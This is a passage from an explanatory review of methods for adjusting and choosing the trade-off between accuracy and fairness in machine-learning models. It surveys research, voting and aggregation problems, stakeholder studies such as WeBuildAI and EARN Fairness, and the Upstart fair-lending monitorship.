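Threshold adjustment leaves the model's scores unchanged, but the accuracy lost as the tolerance tightens depends on those scores. Sakata and Fukuchi's own method trains the model to produce scores that lose less accuracy under later adjustment. Suppose closing the gap completely requires a threshold of .6 for one group. If many of the people this newly excludes score .59, a slightly looser tolerance brings them all back, and each restores .18 correct decisions on average. If they score .51, they return only when the tolerance is much looser, and each restores just .02. When a score lies between the ordinary threshold and the fairest one, the training therefore pushes it towards the fairest one, while still penalising wrong predictions.

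The researchers tested this on Adult, COMPAS and two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. They compared whole trade-off curves, using an area that is larger when a method offers high accuracy and small gaps:

| Dataset | Thresholds on an ordinary model | Sakata and Fukuchi's method | Better of two methods that retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | .73 | .82 | .77 |
| UTKFace | .82 | .86 | .89 |
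| Adult | .79 | .80 | .76 |
| COMPAS | .76 | .82 | .84 |

The new method had a larger average area than ordinary threshold adjustment on all four datasets, but the advantage on COMPAS is doubtful because the median difference across five runs was only .002. The clearest benefit is speed. On CelebA, training took about 50 minutes, compared with 30 for an ordinary model, and each change of setting then took a twentieth of a second. The two methods that retrain took 37 and 76 minutes per setting.

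*You Only Debias Once* avoids group thresholds altogether. Its network has two complete sets of parameters, one that favours accuracy and one that favours fairness, and a setting α between 0 and 1 blends them:

$$\text{parameters used} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{accuracy set} + \alpha \times \text{fairness set}.$$

If a parameter is .2 in the accuracy set and .6 in the fairness set, an α of .25 gives .3. During training, the program picks a random α for each batch of data and penalises the gap in proportion to α, so that the blends work as models themselves. This step is essential, because when Han and colleagues trained two networks separately and blended them afterwards, the halfway blend had a high error rate.

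They tested the method on Adult, three larger sets of US census data, CelebA and a collection of online comments. In most comparisons, the trade-off curve from one blended model was about as good as the curve from 20 separately trained models, and sometimes better. Training took 36% longer on average and used twice the memory. On the employment data, it took 4.25 seconds, compared with 3.53 for an ordinary model, so training 100 ordinary models would take about 353 seconds. (The paper's abstract gives 3.53 and 425 seconds, apparently because the two training times were swapped.)

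The bank needs to know applicants' groups to train this model, but not to use it. But α is harder to interpret than a tolerance, because the user can't tell from an α of .5 how large the gap will be. The developer also has to decide before training how fair the fairest setting can be. When Han and colleagues made the maximum penalty five times as strong, the gap shrank, but in the experiment they highlight, even the least accurate setting of the original model made fewer errors than the new model.

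No published test compares these two methods directly. Han and colleagues compared their method with group thresholds and found that thresholds gave a rougher curve and a narrower range of results. However, they moved the thresholds in steps of .05, which would make any curve look rough.

### When the model follows the preference but loses accuracy

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, aim to follow a stated preference more precisely, but they train a separate model for each preference. The user sets a target ratio between the fairness loss and the prediction loss. A ratio of 2:1 favours accuracy because it tolerates more unfairness, while 1:3 favours fairness. Training first reduces whichever loss is too high for the ratio, then tries to reduce both while keeping the ratio close to the target. Because a small batch of data may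 contain nobody from some groups, the program averages its fairness signal over many batches.

The researchers tested the method on detecting toxic comments, with race as the protected attribute, and on predicting medical occupations from biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. The gap here is an equalised odds score that adds up how far each group's rates are from the overall rates:

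| Target ratio | Toxic comments: accuracy / gap | Occupations: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 73.2% / 7.86 | 88.0% / 7.85 |
| 3:2 | 72.5% / 5.28 | 87.0% / 7.75 |
| 1:1 | 72.1% / 3.47 | 85.3% / 7.84 |
| 2:3 | 71.4% / 2.81 | 83.4% / 7.47 |
| 1:2 | 70.8% / 2.58 | 81.0% / 6.95 |
| 1:3 | 69.8% / 2.55 | 75.8% / 4.25 |

On toxic comments, the control works as a user would hope. Models trained with an ordinary penalty jumped from 74.1% accuracy and a gap of 5.14 at one setting to 50.8% and 0.11 at the next, and Du and colleagues' method produces models between those two. The occupation results are much less useful. Moving from 2:1 to 1:1 lowers accuracy by almost 3 points and leaves the gap unchanged. An ordinary penalty also produced a model with 90.6% accuracy and a gap of 7.38, which is better on both measures than the first four models in that column. A user who moved this control would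 see the model change but wouldn't know that a better one was available.

### Interfaces for choosing a setting

Most people who set the balance will not write training code, so several researchers have built tools that match a person's request to a model. *FAIRPLAI* starts with a collection of models trained under different fairness limits and levels of privacy protection. The user chooses a fairness criterion, a maximum gap, a privacy level and a minimum accuracy. They can use ordinary words, which the tool converts to numbers. "Strict" means a gap of at most 3 percentage points, "moderate" 5 and "lenient" 10. The tool discards models that break the limits and picks the most accurate one left. It then stores the request, the models that qualified, the final choice and the reasons for it in a "selection contract", so an auditor can later check who asked for what.

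The translation worked fairly well in tests. The tool converted every part of a request correctly 86% of the time, and people picked the right plain-language description of a setting 91% of the time. They most often confused "strict" with "moderate", or one fairness criterion with a similar one. The selected models met both the fairness and accuracy targets on three of five datasets. On a diabetes dataset, the fairness gap was 7 points against a target of 5, and accuracy was 76% against a target of 78%. The accuracy figures should be treated with caution, because the paper reports 82% for the selected model on the Adult dataset but only 51% for a fair and private model on the same data in another comparison.

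The December 2025 paper *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* lets people combine several ideas of fairness instead of choosing one. It has eight measures, which come from three yes-or-no choices:

- whether to compare matched individuals or whole groups
- whether to compare only people of similar merit, or to treat existing differences between groups as something to correct
- whether to count everyone or only people who truly have the outcome.

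Each measure is a ratio, where 1 means equal treatment. Users give each measure a weight and set the overall strength of fairness, and the developer retrains the model for each combination. Developers still decide which facts count as merit. For German Credit, the researchers counted only credit history.

In one of their examples, a model predicts which Americans will need ten or more medical visits in a year. No healthcare providers or public health officials took part. The researchers assumed that providers want similar predictions for similar patients who need care, and that officials want similar predictions for white and non-white people overall.

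| Weight on providers' / officials' measure | Providers' measure | Officials' measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 / .1 | .87 | .92 | 84.7% |
| .5 / .5 | .81 | .93 | 85.1% |
| .1 / .9 | .72 | .95 | 85.4% |

Users can't easily predict the results from the weights. Moving most of the weight to the officials' measure improves it by only .03 but lowers the providers' measure by .15, below the .8 that the common 80% convention would require. A provider who agreed to a weight of .1 without seeing this table might be surprised, so an interface should show the results next to the weights.

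*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more of the work to AI. The user uploads data and sets a limit on the gap, and an agent built on a language model prepares the data and trains a model to fit. With a limit of 5 points, the gaps in 40 tests ranged from 4.1 to 6.0 points, and 23 exceeded the limit. All were within the one-point margin that the researchers allowed, but a user with a legal limit of 5 points would have to set a lower one. Accuracy also depended on the choice of language model. On one task, predicting who would pass the bar exam, it ranged from 72.5% to 90.7% with the same limit and training method.

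Commercial tools appear to offer less control. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, used hiring data to audit eight products and code libraries that build models automatically. Most did not let users meaningfully adjust fairness settings, and few showed the trade-off between fairness and performance.

### Settings for individual users

A bank would find it hard to justify giving each applicant a personal fairness setting, because two people with the same finances could then get different decisions. Personal settings are easier to justify in a recommender, which can usually change one person's suggested films or jobs with little effect on anyone else's. It could let each user choose which personal attributes it disregards, such as gender or age.

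Deleting the attribute from the user's profile would not be enough, because viewing or search history can reveal it, just as a postcode can reveal race. Adversarial training, which Han and colleagues used as a comparison method, is one solution. A second network is trained to predict the person's group from the first network's output, and the first network is trained to make that prediction fail. A recommender could train a filter for each attribute this way and apply only the filters that the user selects. Five attributes allow 32 combinations, so the filters would have to work together without a separate model for each combination.

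Unlike the bank's slider, such a switch would control what the service infers about one person. It might make that person's recommendations less relevant, and it would not ensure that men and women see equally well-paid jobs overall, especially if only a few people used it.

### Where the control fails

Developers choose a setting using past data, so the balance it produces can change when the model makes decisions about new people. Suppose thresholds of .6 and .4 approve 45% of each group this year. If a local employer closes and a tenth of the second group drops from just above .4 to just below it, that group's approval rate next year will be 35%, creating a 10-point gap even though the setting hasn't changed. The bank can restore demographic parity quickly because it needs only recent scores and group labels. To restore equal opportunity, it has to wait until it knows who repaid, which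 may take years.

A result can also fail on new data even when the population hasn't changed. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a rival method had lower training losses than theirs for the two preferences that most favoured accuracy, but its fairness results for those preferences were worse on unseen data.

As in Narla's COMPAS test, small groups make the measured gap unreliable. If the two groups' approval rates are p₁ and p₂, and the test data contain n₁ and n₂ people from them, the usual 95% margin of error is

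$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

With approval rates near 50%, this gives:

| People in each group | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.9 |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 |

Moving a slider from a tolerance of 5 points to 4 is therefore a finer adjustment than a test on 1,000 people per group can reliably measure. In the weighted framework's tests on the 1,000 German Credit records, accuracy and fairness moved erratically as the fairness strength increased. Binary search makes the problem worse because it stops as soon as the measured gap is just inside the tolerance. Even if nothing changes, the gap among new applicants will then exceed the tolerance about half the time. A developer who needs to stay within a limit should aim for a smaller gap and accept the extra loss of accuracy.

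Sakata and Fukuchi's method is also limited to two groups, and it doesn't cover equalised odds. They note that the simple threshold rule no longer holds for groups defined by several attributes at once, such as race and gender.

Sometimes the bank doesn't know which group people belong to, so it can't use group thresholds. *You Only Debias Once* can make decisions without group labels, but it needs them for training, and the bank needs them to check the result. Guessing the labels introduces another bias. If the real gap between two equally large groups is 20 points and the bank randomly assigns 10% of each group to the other, it will measure a gap of only 16 points. With 20% in the wrong group, it will measure 12, so a model could appear to meet a tolerance of 15 points while exceeding it by 5.

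## Combining disagreeing preferences into one criterion

A bank may be able to change its model's balance between accuracy and fairness in a fraction of a second, but it can apply only one setting at a time to all its applicants. Someone therefore has to combine everything people want from the model into a single ranking of settings. This is difficult even for one person, who may care about accuracy, equal opportunity and demographic parity at once.

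### One person with several goals

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that such a person should score models with a weighted sum. He adapts a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of different people. Kinney imagines that each of the person's goals belongs to a separate agent who cares about nothing else, so one agent wants only accuracy and another wants only a small gap. The argument concerns gambles, because nobody knows exactly how a model will perform on new applicants. It has three premises:

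- Each agent has a utility function, which turns a result (such as a gap of 8 points) into a number for how good it is, and compares gambles by their average utility.
- The person also compares gambles by the average of a single overall score.
- If every agent is indifferent between two gambles, the person is indifferent too.

Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the overall score must have the form

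$$\text{overall} = \alpha + w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots$$

where each u is one agent's utility, each w is its weight, and α is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The third premise is the controversial one. Compare two gambles on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 90% accurate, no gap | 80% accurate, 20-point gap |
| Gamble 2 | 90% accurate, 20-point gap | 80% accurate, no gap |

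Both gambles give the accuracy agent a 50% chance of 90% accuracy, and both give the fairness agent a 50% chance of no gap. Neither agent has a reason to prefer one gamble to the other, so the premise requires the person to be indifferent. But someone who especially wants to avoid a model that is both inaccurate and unfair would choose Gamble 2.

Kinney discusses a related objection by the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who think what matters is how things turn out once the uncertainty is over. He accepts that the objection has force when the agents are real people, since one of them could end up very badly off. But his agents are imaginary, so a bad result for an agent wrongs nobody. That answers the complaint about wronging people, but the person choosing between the gambles may still care about the combination of results.

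For such cases, Kinney allows utility functions that depend on several measures at once. The theorem still holds but rules out very little, because a person could put their whole view of accuracy and fairness into one such function and give it a weight of 1. The weighted sum is a real restriction only if each utility depends on a single measure. Kinney also notes that the theorem needs this particular premise. If the person only has to prefer a gamble whenever every agent strictly prefers it, the score need not be a weighted sum.

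### What the argument leaves open

Kinney chooses not to specify the weights and thinks people should settle them by deliberation. He also leaves the utility functions open, and his illustration with 7,212 COMPAS records shows how much they matter. He used two measures of accuracy, both of which are zero for perfect predictions and negative otherwise. The Brier score is based on the squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes, while the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. For fairness, he used the 14.5-point gap between the average risk COMPAS gave Black defendants who did not reoffend (nearly 44%) and the average it gave other defendants (29%).

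| Measure | Result | Utility as 1 ÷ size of result | Utility with a logarithm for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | −.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |

With the first set of utilities, COMPAS scores highest for someone who cares only about equal opportunity, which is strange for a tool best known for being unfair. Kinney suggests either accepting that COMPAS is more inaccurate than it is unfair, or using a utility function that penalizes gaps more heavily. With the logarithm, COMPAS scores highest for someone who cares only about the Brier score.

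Neither comparison means much, because multiplying the gap's utility by a fifth would lower 6.90 to 1.38 without changing the fairness agent's rankings. Kinney says that the score is mainly for comparing different models under fixed weights and utilities, and the shape of the utility function matters in those comparisons. Suppose a rival tool has a Brier score of −.55 and a gap of 13 points, and the two measures have equal weight. The rival scores higher with the first utility function, 4.76 to 4.54, but COMPAS scores higher with the logarithm, 2.05 to 1.93.

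### A model that no weight selects

In practice, people often skip the utility functions and subtract a weighted gap directly from accuracy, as with the trade-off weight. Like a training penalty, this shortcut can miss a model that someone has good reason to want. Here are three invented models, all on the Pareto front:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Score, weight .3 | Score, weight .5 | Score, weight .7 |
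|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 | 84 | 80 | 76 |
| B | 83% | 8 | 80.6 | 79 | 77.4 |
| C | 80% | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

B beats A only if the weight on fairness is above 7/12 (about .58), and it beats C only if that weight is below 3/8 (.375). No weight meets both conditions, so A or C always has the best score. Yet a person who wants the most accurate option with a gap of at most 8 points should choose B.

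*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) raised this problem for neural networks. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example of three decision policies where a weighted sum can't select the one with the highest value. Both papers instead use Chebyshev scoring, which compares each model with an ideal one and picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 90% accuracy with no gap, and a point of accuracy counts the same as a point of gap, the largest shortfalls are 20 points for A, 8 for B and 10 for C, so this method picks B.

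The example is consistent with Kinney's theorem, which adds up utilities, because a utility need not fall in a straight line as the gap grows. If the person minds large gaps disproportionately, the score could be accuracy minus .03 times the square of the gap. B then scores highest, at 81.1, against 78 for A and 80 for C. But this score suits only people whose concern accelerates as the gap grows. In Mourali and colleagues' follow-up, the average participant gave up less accuracy per point for larger gaps, and a score that curves that way makes B even harder to select than a straight-line score does.

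Another reply is that nobody needs B, because randomising between A and C is better. If the bank uses A with 40% probability and C with 60%, average accuracy is .4 × 90 + .6 × 80 = 84%, and the average gap is .4 × 20 = 8 points. That is one point more accurate than B for the same gap.

If the bank draws one model at random and uses it for everyone, the gap will be either 20 points or zero, with a 40% chance of exceeding the limit. If it draws separately for each applicant, the groups' approval rates average out and the gap is about 8 points in a large population. But two applicants with identical records may then get different answers by chance, which would be hard to explain to the one who was refused.

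### Limits that people will not trade

Some people treat a fairness limit as absolute. A weighted sum can approximate this by subtracting, say, 200 points from the score of any model with a gap above 8. No gain in accuracy could make up for a certain breach. But a 1% chance of a breach would lower the average score by only 2 points, so 3 more points of accuracy would outweigh it. A larger penalty reduces the acceptable risk, but never to zero. Someone who refuses any risk of a breach therefore has no overall score of the kind that Kinney's second premise requires.

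That position is coherent but almost impossible to act on. Given the margin of error in a test on 1,000 people per group, a measured gap of 8 points could easily be a real gap of 11. A larger test shrinks the margin but doesn't remove it, and the applicants change over time. A person with an absolute limit therefore has to decide how much risk of exceeding it they will accept. They can still refuse to trade the limit itself for accuracy by discarding every model that fails the test, then choosing the most accurate one left.

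### When majorities go round in circles

With several people, even a clear ranking from each may not produce one for the group. Suppose three people rank the same three models:

| Person | Preference | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Trade-off weight of .2 | A, B, C |
| Omar | Gap of at most 8, then accuracy | B, C, A |
| Ruth | Trade-off weight of .52 | C, A, B |

Maya and Ruth prefer A to B, Maya and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Ruth prefer C to A. Whichever model the bank adopts, two of the three people would prefer the same other model. If the bank holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining model, the order decides the result. C wins if A and B compete first, A wins if B and C do, and B wins if A and C do.

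The Borda rule, a points system, leaves this group with a tie. Each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third, so every model gets 3 points. The problem isn't limited to these two rules. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) explains that, by Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule for combining preferences can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions all at once, so choosing a rule means choosing which conditions to keep.

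The cycle depends on B being a poor compromise. If B were 86% accurate, Ruth would rank it first, and it would beat A two votes to one and C three to none. There is no cycle when the models form a line from most accurate to fairest and everyone likes a model less the further it is from their favourite. The favourite of the middle person (or of one of the middle two, if there is an even number of people) then can't lose a majority vote. So a single slider is relatively safe if the models in the middle of its range aren't poor compromises. With a second fairness criterion or another pair of groups, the models no longer form a single line, and cycles become possible again.

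Voting rules can also pick different winners when there is no cycle. If three people rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then a majority prefers A to each alternative. The Borda rule gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. If the bank takes C off the list, A wins under both rules, even though nobody ranked C first. Whoever draws up the list of models can therefore influence the result. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar difference in job matching. Methods based on majority comparisons favour the matches most voters want, while the Borda rule also tends to favour more niche goals.

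### When the average suits nobody

Averaging people's settings avoids cycles but can produce a model that no one asked for. Suppose half the population will accept no gap and the other half will accept a gap of up to 20 points. The average tolerance is 10 points, which selects B. B still exceeds the first half's limit, and it gives up 7 points of accuracy for a reduction the second half didn't ask for. Democrats and Republicans disagreed enough in Mourali and colleagues' survey to make this a practical concern.

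A compromise can even be everyone's last choice. Two people with trade-off weights of .45 and .55 nearly agree, but the first prefers A, the second prefers C, and both rank B, the compromise, last.

Averaging also rewards people for exaggerating. If three people want tolerances of 4, 10 and 16 points, the average is 10, but the first person can lower it to about 8.7 by asking for zero. The median, or middle value, would stay at 10 if that person asked for anything below 10.

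Other rules protect whoever does worst. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, by Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, simulates a bank, a loan applicant and a regulator who each rate a full loan, a smaller loan and a refusal, and compares several rules for combining their ratings. One rule, maximin, takes the lowest rating each decision receives and chooses the decision for which it is highest. In an invented example, the bank rates the full loan .4, the smaller loan .6 and the refusal .7, while the applicant rates them 1, .6 and .1. Adding up the ratings favours the full loan, while maximin favours the smaller one. Both rules assume that a rating of .6 means as much to the bank as to the applicant, which nobody can check.

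In tests on Lending Club records, rules that pursued a single goal tended to be more accurate, and the compromise rules did better on demographic parity. But the researchers wrote the parties' preferences themselves, added random noise, and assumed that everyone was honest. Their system also picks the best compromise rule with a weighted sum of performance measures, so a user still has to choose weights, but at a later stage.

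### Food donations decided by vote

The most complete attempt with real people is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a year-long collaboration with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. The charity had to balance efficiency (short trips) against equity (more food for the organisations whose clients need it most). Staff chose each recipient by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

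Staff, donors, volunteers and people who worked for recipient organisations each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by travel time, local poverty and six other facts. A program used each participant's answers to build a model of their priorities. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. When asked which represented them better, ten chose the model and five chose their own rules. One volunteer's model matched only 56% of her answers to new questions, while the rules she wrote matched 80%.

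For each donation, the 23 personal models ranked all the eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. A staff member then chose from the top twelve.

The votes were unequal. All but one of the participants who were asked thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and the researchers averaged their suggestions:

| Group | Share of votes | Personal models | Share per model |
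|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2% |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8% |

Each staff member therefore had about five times the influence of someone from a recipient organisation. Participants justified this on the grounds that staff knew the whole operation.

The researchers simulated the system's choices on 1,760 past donations and compared them with the staff's. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations would have got about 20% of the total, instead of 5%. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Equity and efficiency both improved in the simulation, which suggests that the staff's decisions were well inside the Pareto front. The test can't show how much the voting contributed,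 because the researchers compared the system only with staff decisions and random choice. A simple rule that favoured poor areas nearby might have done as well.

Some organisations would have received less food. The busiest recipient got 59 donations under the staff's choices, but no organisation got more than 20 in the simulation. The people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because the charity had no contact details for clients. According to *WeBuildAI*, the top twelve often didn't include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those too. One volunteer was troubled that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, her main concerns. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less.

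These participants mostly agreed on which way each factor should count but differed on how much. All of them favoured areas with more poverty and worse access to food. Lee and colleagues leave open whether voting would work when opinions are polarised, and suggest that people might need to deliberate in public first.

### Negotiating a fairness criterion

Participants in another Glasgow study had to reach agreement by talking. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people without a background in AI an hour each to explore eight fairness metrics for a credit-rating model, rank their top three and set tolerances. The researchers then formed three teams of six, deliberately mixing people with different preferences, and asked each team to make a choice that every member approved, though one person didn't attend.

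Three metrics dominated the first choices. Seven people chose conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates between groups among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same type of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, and five chose consistency, which asks whether an applicant gets the same prediction as the five most similar ones. (Two people ranked the last two equally.)

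Tolerances for gaps between groups varied just as much, from 0 to 30 points, with an average of about 9.3. A model with a 9-point gap would be within the average but exceed the limits of nine of the 18 people. Two people set a tolerance of zero, so a rule that respected everyone's limit would allow no gap at all, whatever the other 16 accepted.

The teams took different routes to agreement:

- Team 1 used majority votes to eliminate the least popular metrics and then split three to three. It settled on conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness for a second look at individual complaints.
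- Team 2 asked everyone to defend their choices, after which nobody had changed their mind. Voting failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. It finally combined conditional statistical parity with both of the popular individual metrics.
- Team 3 held a debate in which a few people did most of the talking. It put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

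All three teams reached agreement by adding metrics together. Four of the 17 participants still found their first choice missing from their team's answer. Two had wanted equal opportunity or equalised odds, and the other two consistency.

A points system that gave 3, 2 and 1 points to each person's top three metrics would have ranked conditional statistical parity first with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Yet every team adopted counterfactual fairness, and only one adopted consistency. Luo and colleagues are wary of using such a tally to break a deadlock because it treats a social disagreement as a technical problem.

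The teams' agreements are also incomplete, because the teams had to choose metrics but not agree on tolerances or on how much accuracy to give up. A bank that received Team 2's answer would know which three measurements to take, but not what to do if improving one made another worse.

### Counting people or counting groups

Developers often combine preferences without a vote, by training a model on many people's judgements. Whoever supplies the most judgements then has the most influence. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied this in content moderation, where a platform decides which comments to delete. The researchers showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as women in one and men in the other. For each of 20 pairs, each worker said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other.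 The researchers had picked pairs that earlier participants disagreed about.

Answers varied with age, politics and education. For example, people whose education ended with high school had about a fifth lower odds of accepting different treatment of the two comments than people with a bachelor's degree.

Lerner and colleagues then trained models to predict the answers, each using data from one demographic group. To get enough data, they added judgements from an earlier study and switched from people's own opinions to their guesses about what the average American would say, so the results concern perceptions of public opinion more than personal values. Models trained on answers from different genders, races and age groups performed differently on a common test. But training a model on a group's own answers did not usually make it the best at predicting that group. Most models predicted the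 answers of people aged 38 and over better than those of younger people, whichever age group had supplied the training data.

The researchers also compared two ways of sharing influence. A single model trained on all the labels gave each label equal weight. An ensemble of models, each trained on one group's labels, gave each model one vote, so a small group counted as much as a large one. The table shows each approach's balanced accuracy in predicting the answers of different groups. Guessing would score 50%.

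| Group | Every label counts equally | Every group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| White | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Non-white | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| 38 and over | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| Under 38 | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Democrats | 57.7% | 61.4% |
| Independents | 66.0% | 70.6% |
| Republicans | 61.7% | 63.1% |

The ensemble did better for men and women too, so eight of the nine groups gained. People under 38 gained nothing, and the difference between the age groups grew from 5.5 points to 10.4. The difference between white and non-white people also grew slightly, although both groups gained. Some of the improvement may not come from equal representation, because combining several models often improves predictions regardless of who supplied the data.

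Giving every group one vote also requires someone to define the groups. Lerner and colleagues put everyone who was not white into one category, so people with different experiences shared a vote. Only 12 non-binary people took part, too few for a separate analysis, and the ensemble had no model for them.

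## Who may set the balance, and within what limits

Someone has to decide whose preferences count before anyone can combine them. At the Pittsburgh food charity, the people who ate the food had no vote. Who should have a say depends partly on whom the result affects.

### Personal and shared settings

Someone who tells a job recommender to ignore their gender mainly changes their own suggestions, and can switch back if they don't like them. This may slightly affect others, because a user who starts seeing better-paid vacancies might get a job that would have gone to someone else. But the setting doesn't control what other people see, so there is little reason to ask for their permission.

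A loan officer who chooses a lending model's balance bears almost none of the consequences. Suppose the bank with twenty applicants has three loan officers and lets each pick a rule. Two applicants, one from each group, both score .40:

| Officer's rule | Regular applicant | Protected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| .55 for everyone | Refused | Refused |
| .30 for everyone | Approved | Approved |
| .55 regular, .30 protected | Refused | Approved |

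If the bank assigns applicants to officers at random, the regular applicant has a one in three chance of a loan and the protected applicant has a two in three chance. Each officer may have good reasons for their rule, but an applicant who is refused could have got the loan from a different officer.

The mixture is also a bad compromise. Averaged over the three officers, the bank is 63% accurate and has a 10-point gap among good payers. If all three used separate thresholds, it would be 65% accurate and have a 3-point gap.

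Letting applicants choose the rule wouldn't help, because everyone who scored between .30 and .55 would pick one that approved them. The bank would then in effect apply a threshold of .30 to everyone, which is the least accurate of the three rules.

### Who has a claim to choose

A shared decision therefore needs one setting. One view is that the organisation and the community it serves should choose it, because they know how errors affect people. A borrower wrongly refused by one bank can try another, but a welfare applicant usually has only one city to apply to. The organisation and community can also find out how much fairness their own system gains for a given loss of accuracy. Giving up two percentage points of accuracy may close most of the fairness gap in one system and hardly any of it in another, so a single national limit would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

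Taking part can also make people more willing to accept a result they dislike, as it did for one volunteer at the food charity.

The main objection to letting users set the balance is that protection from discrimination is a right, and rights don't depend on how many people support them. Suppose 80% of a town's residents belong to the regular group and vote to keep the threshold at .55 for everyone. Good payers in the protected group are refused more often because of that vote, but the vote gives them no reason to think this is fair.

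Supporters of local choice can reply that someone still has to turn the right into a criterion. The common criteria conflict, and discrimination law rarely sets a numerical standard. Rights may rule out some settings, such as one chosen to keep a minority out, and still leave several that reasonable people could defend. This is a good argument for local choice, but only within limits set by someone other than the people choosing.

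A more practical worry is that deployers will choose the fairness criterion that suits them. The bank can keep its profit-maximising threshold and still call itself fair if it chooses demographic parity, because its approval rates pass the 80% convention, and doesn't mention the good payers it refuses. This would be harder if deployers had to name their criterion before measuring anything, or if an outside monitor had access to the model. But deployers have often seen the numbers already, and a monitor may have no power to make them act.

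People affected by a decision have their own interests too. A loan applicant, for example, may care little about the bank's losses. But affected people know best what a wrong decision does to them. Surveys of the general public can replace their views only if other people share those views or can at least predict them.

### Claimants and everyone else

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK. In the first two studies, participants read that an AI program would decide a welfare application some weeks faster than a public servant but would wrongly reject more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants answered as they thought non-claimants would, and vice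 versa.

| | US (987 people) | UK (1,462 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections people accepted per week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Claimants' average rating of the AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Non-claimants' prediction of claimants' ratings | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' prediction of non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (not significant) |

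Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept AI, and non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept faster but less accurate decisions. In the UK study, non-claimants still overestimated this even though participants earned a small bonus for each accurate prediction. There was no credible evidence that knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits improved their predictions.

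In the third study, 800 Americans chose between two AI programs, so a general dislike of AI couldn't explain their answers. For each percentage point cut from the waiting time, claimants would accept a 0.2-point loss of accuracy. Non-claimants answering as if they were claimants accepted 0.4 points, twice as much as claimants did. Claimants answering as if they were non-claimants accepted 0.3 points, the same as non-claimants did when answering for themselves. But each group misjudged how much accuracy alone mattered to the other by about 8 points, so claimants did not understand the other group better on every measure.

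These studies asked people to weigh accuracy against speed, not against fairness. Participants saw no comparison between groups of applicants, and claimants and non-claimants differed only modestly. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of setting a welfare system's balance by public survey. About a fifth of the US sample were claimants, so the overall average was only about 1 point from the non-claimants' average but nearly 5 points from the claimants'.

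### Upstart's less discriminatory alternative

Upstart is a US lending platform whose machine learning model uses unconventional data, including where applicants went to college. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged graduates of some minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The firm's last public report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), explains what they could not agree on.

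The monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual variables were acting as close substitutes for race or sex, but it did find a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a gap like this is not automatically illegal. It leads to three questions:

1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
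3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need?

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about the third question, specifically about when a lower accuracy score means that a fairer model no longer serves the business need. A fairer model often scores slightly lower on the lender's accuracy measure because the lender built the original model to maximise that measure.

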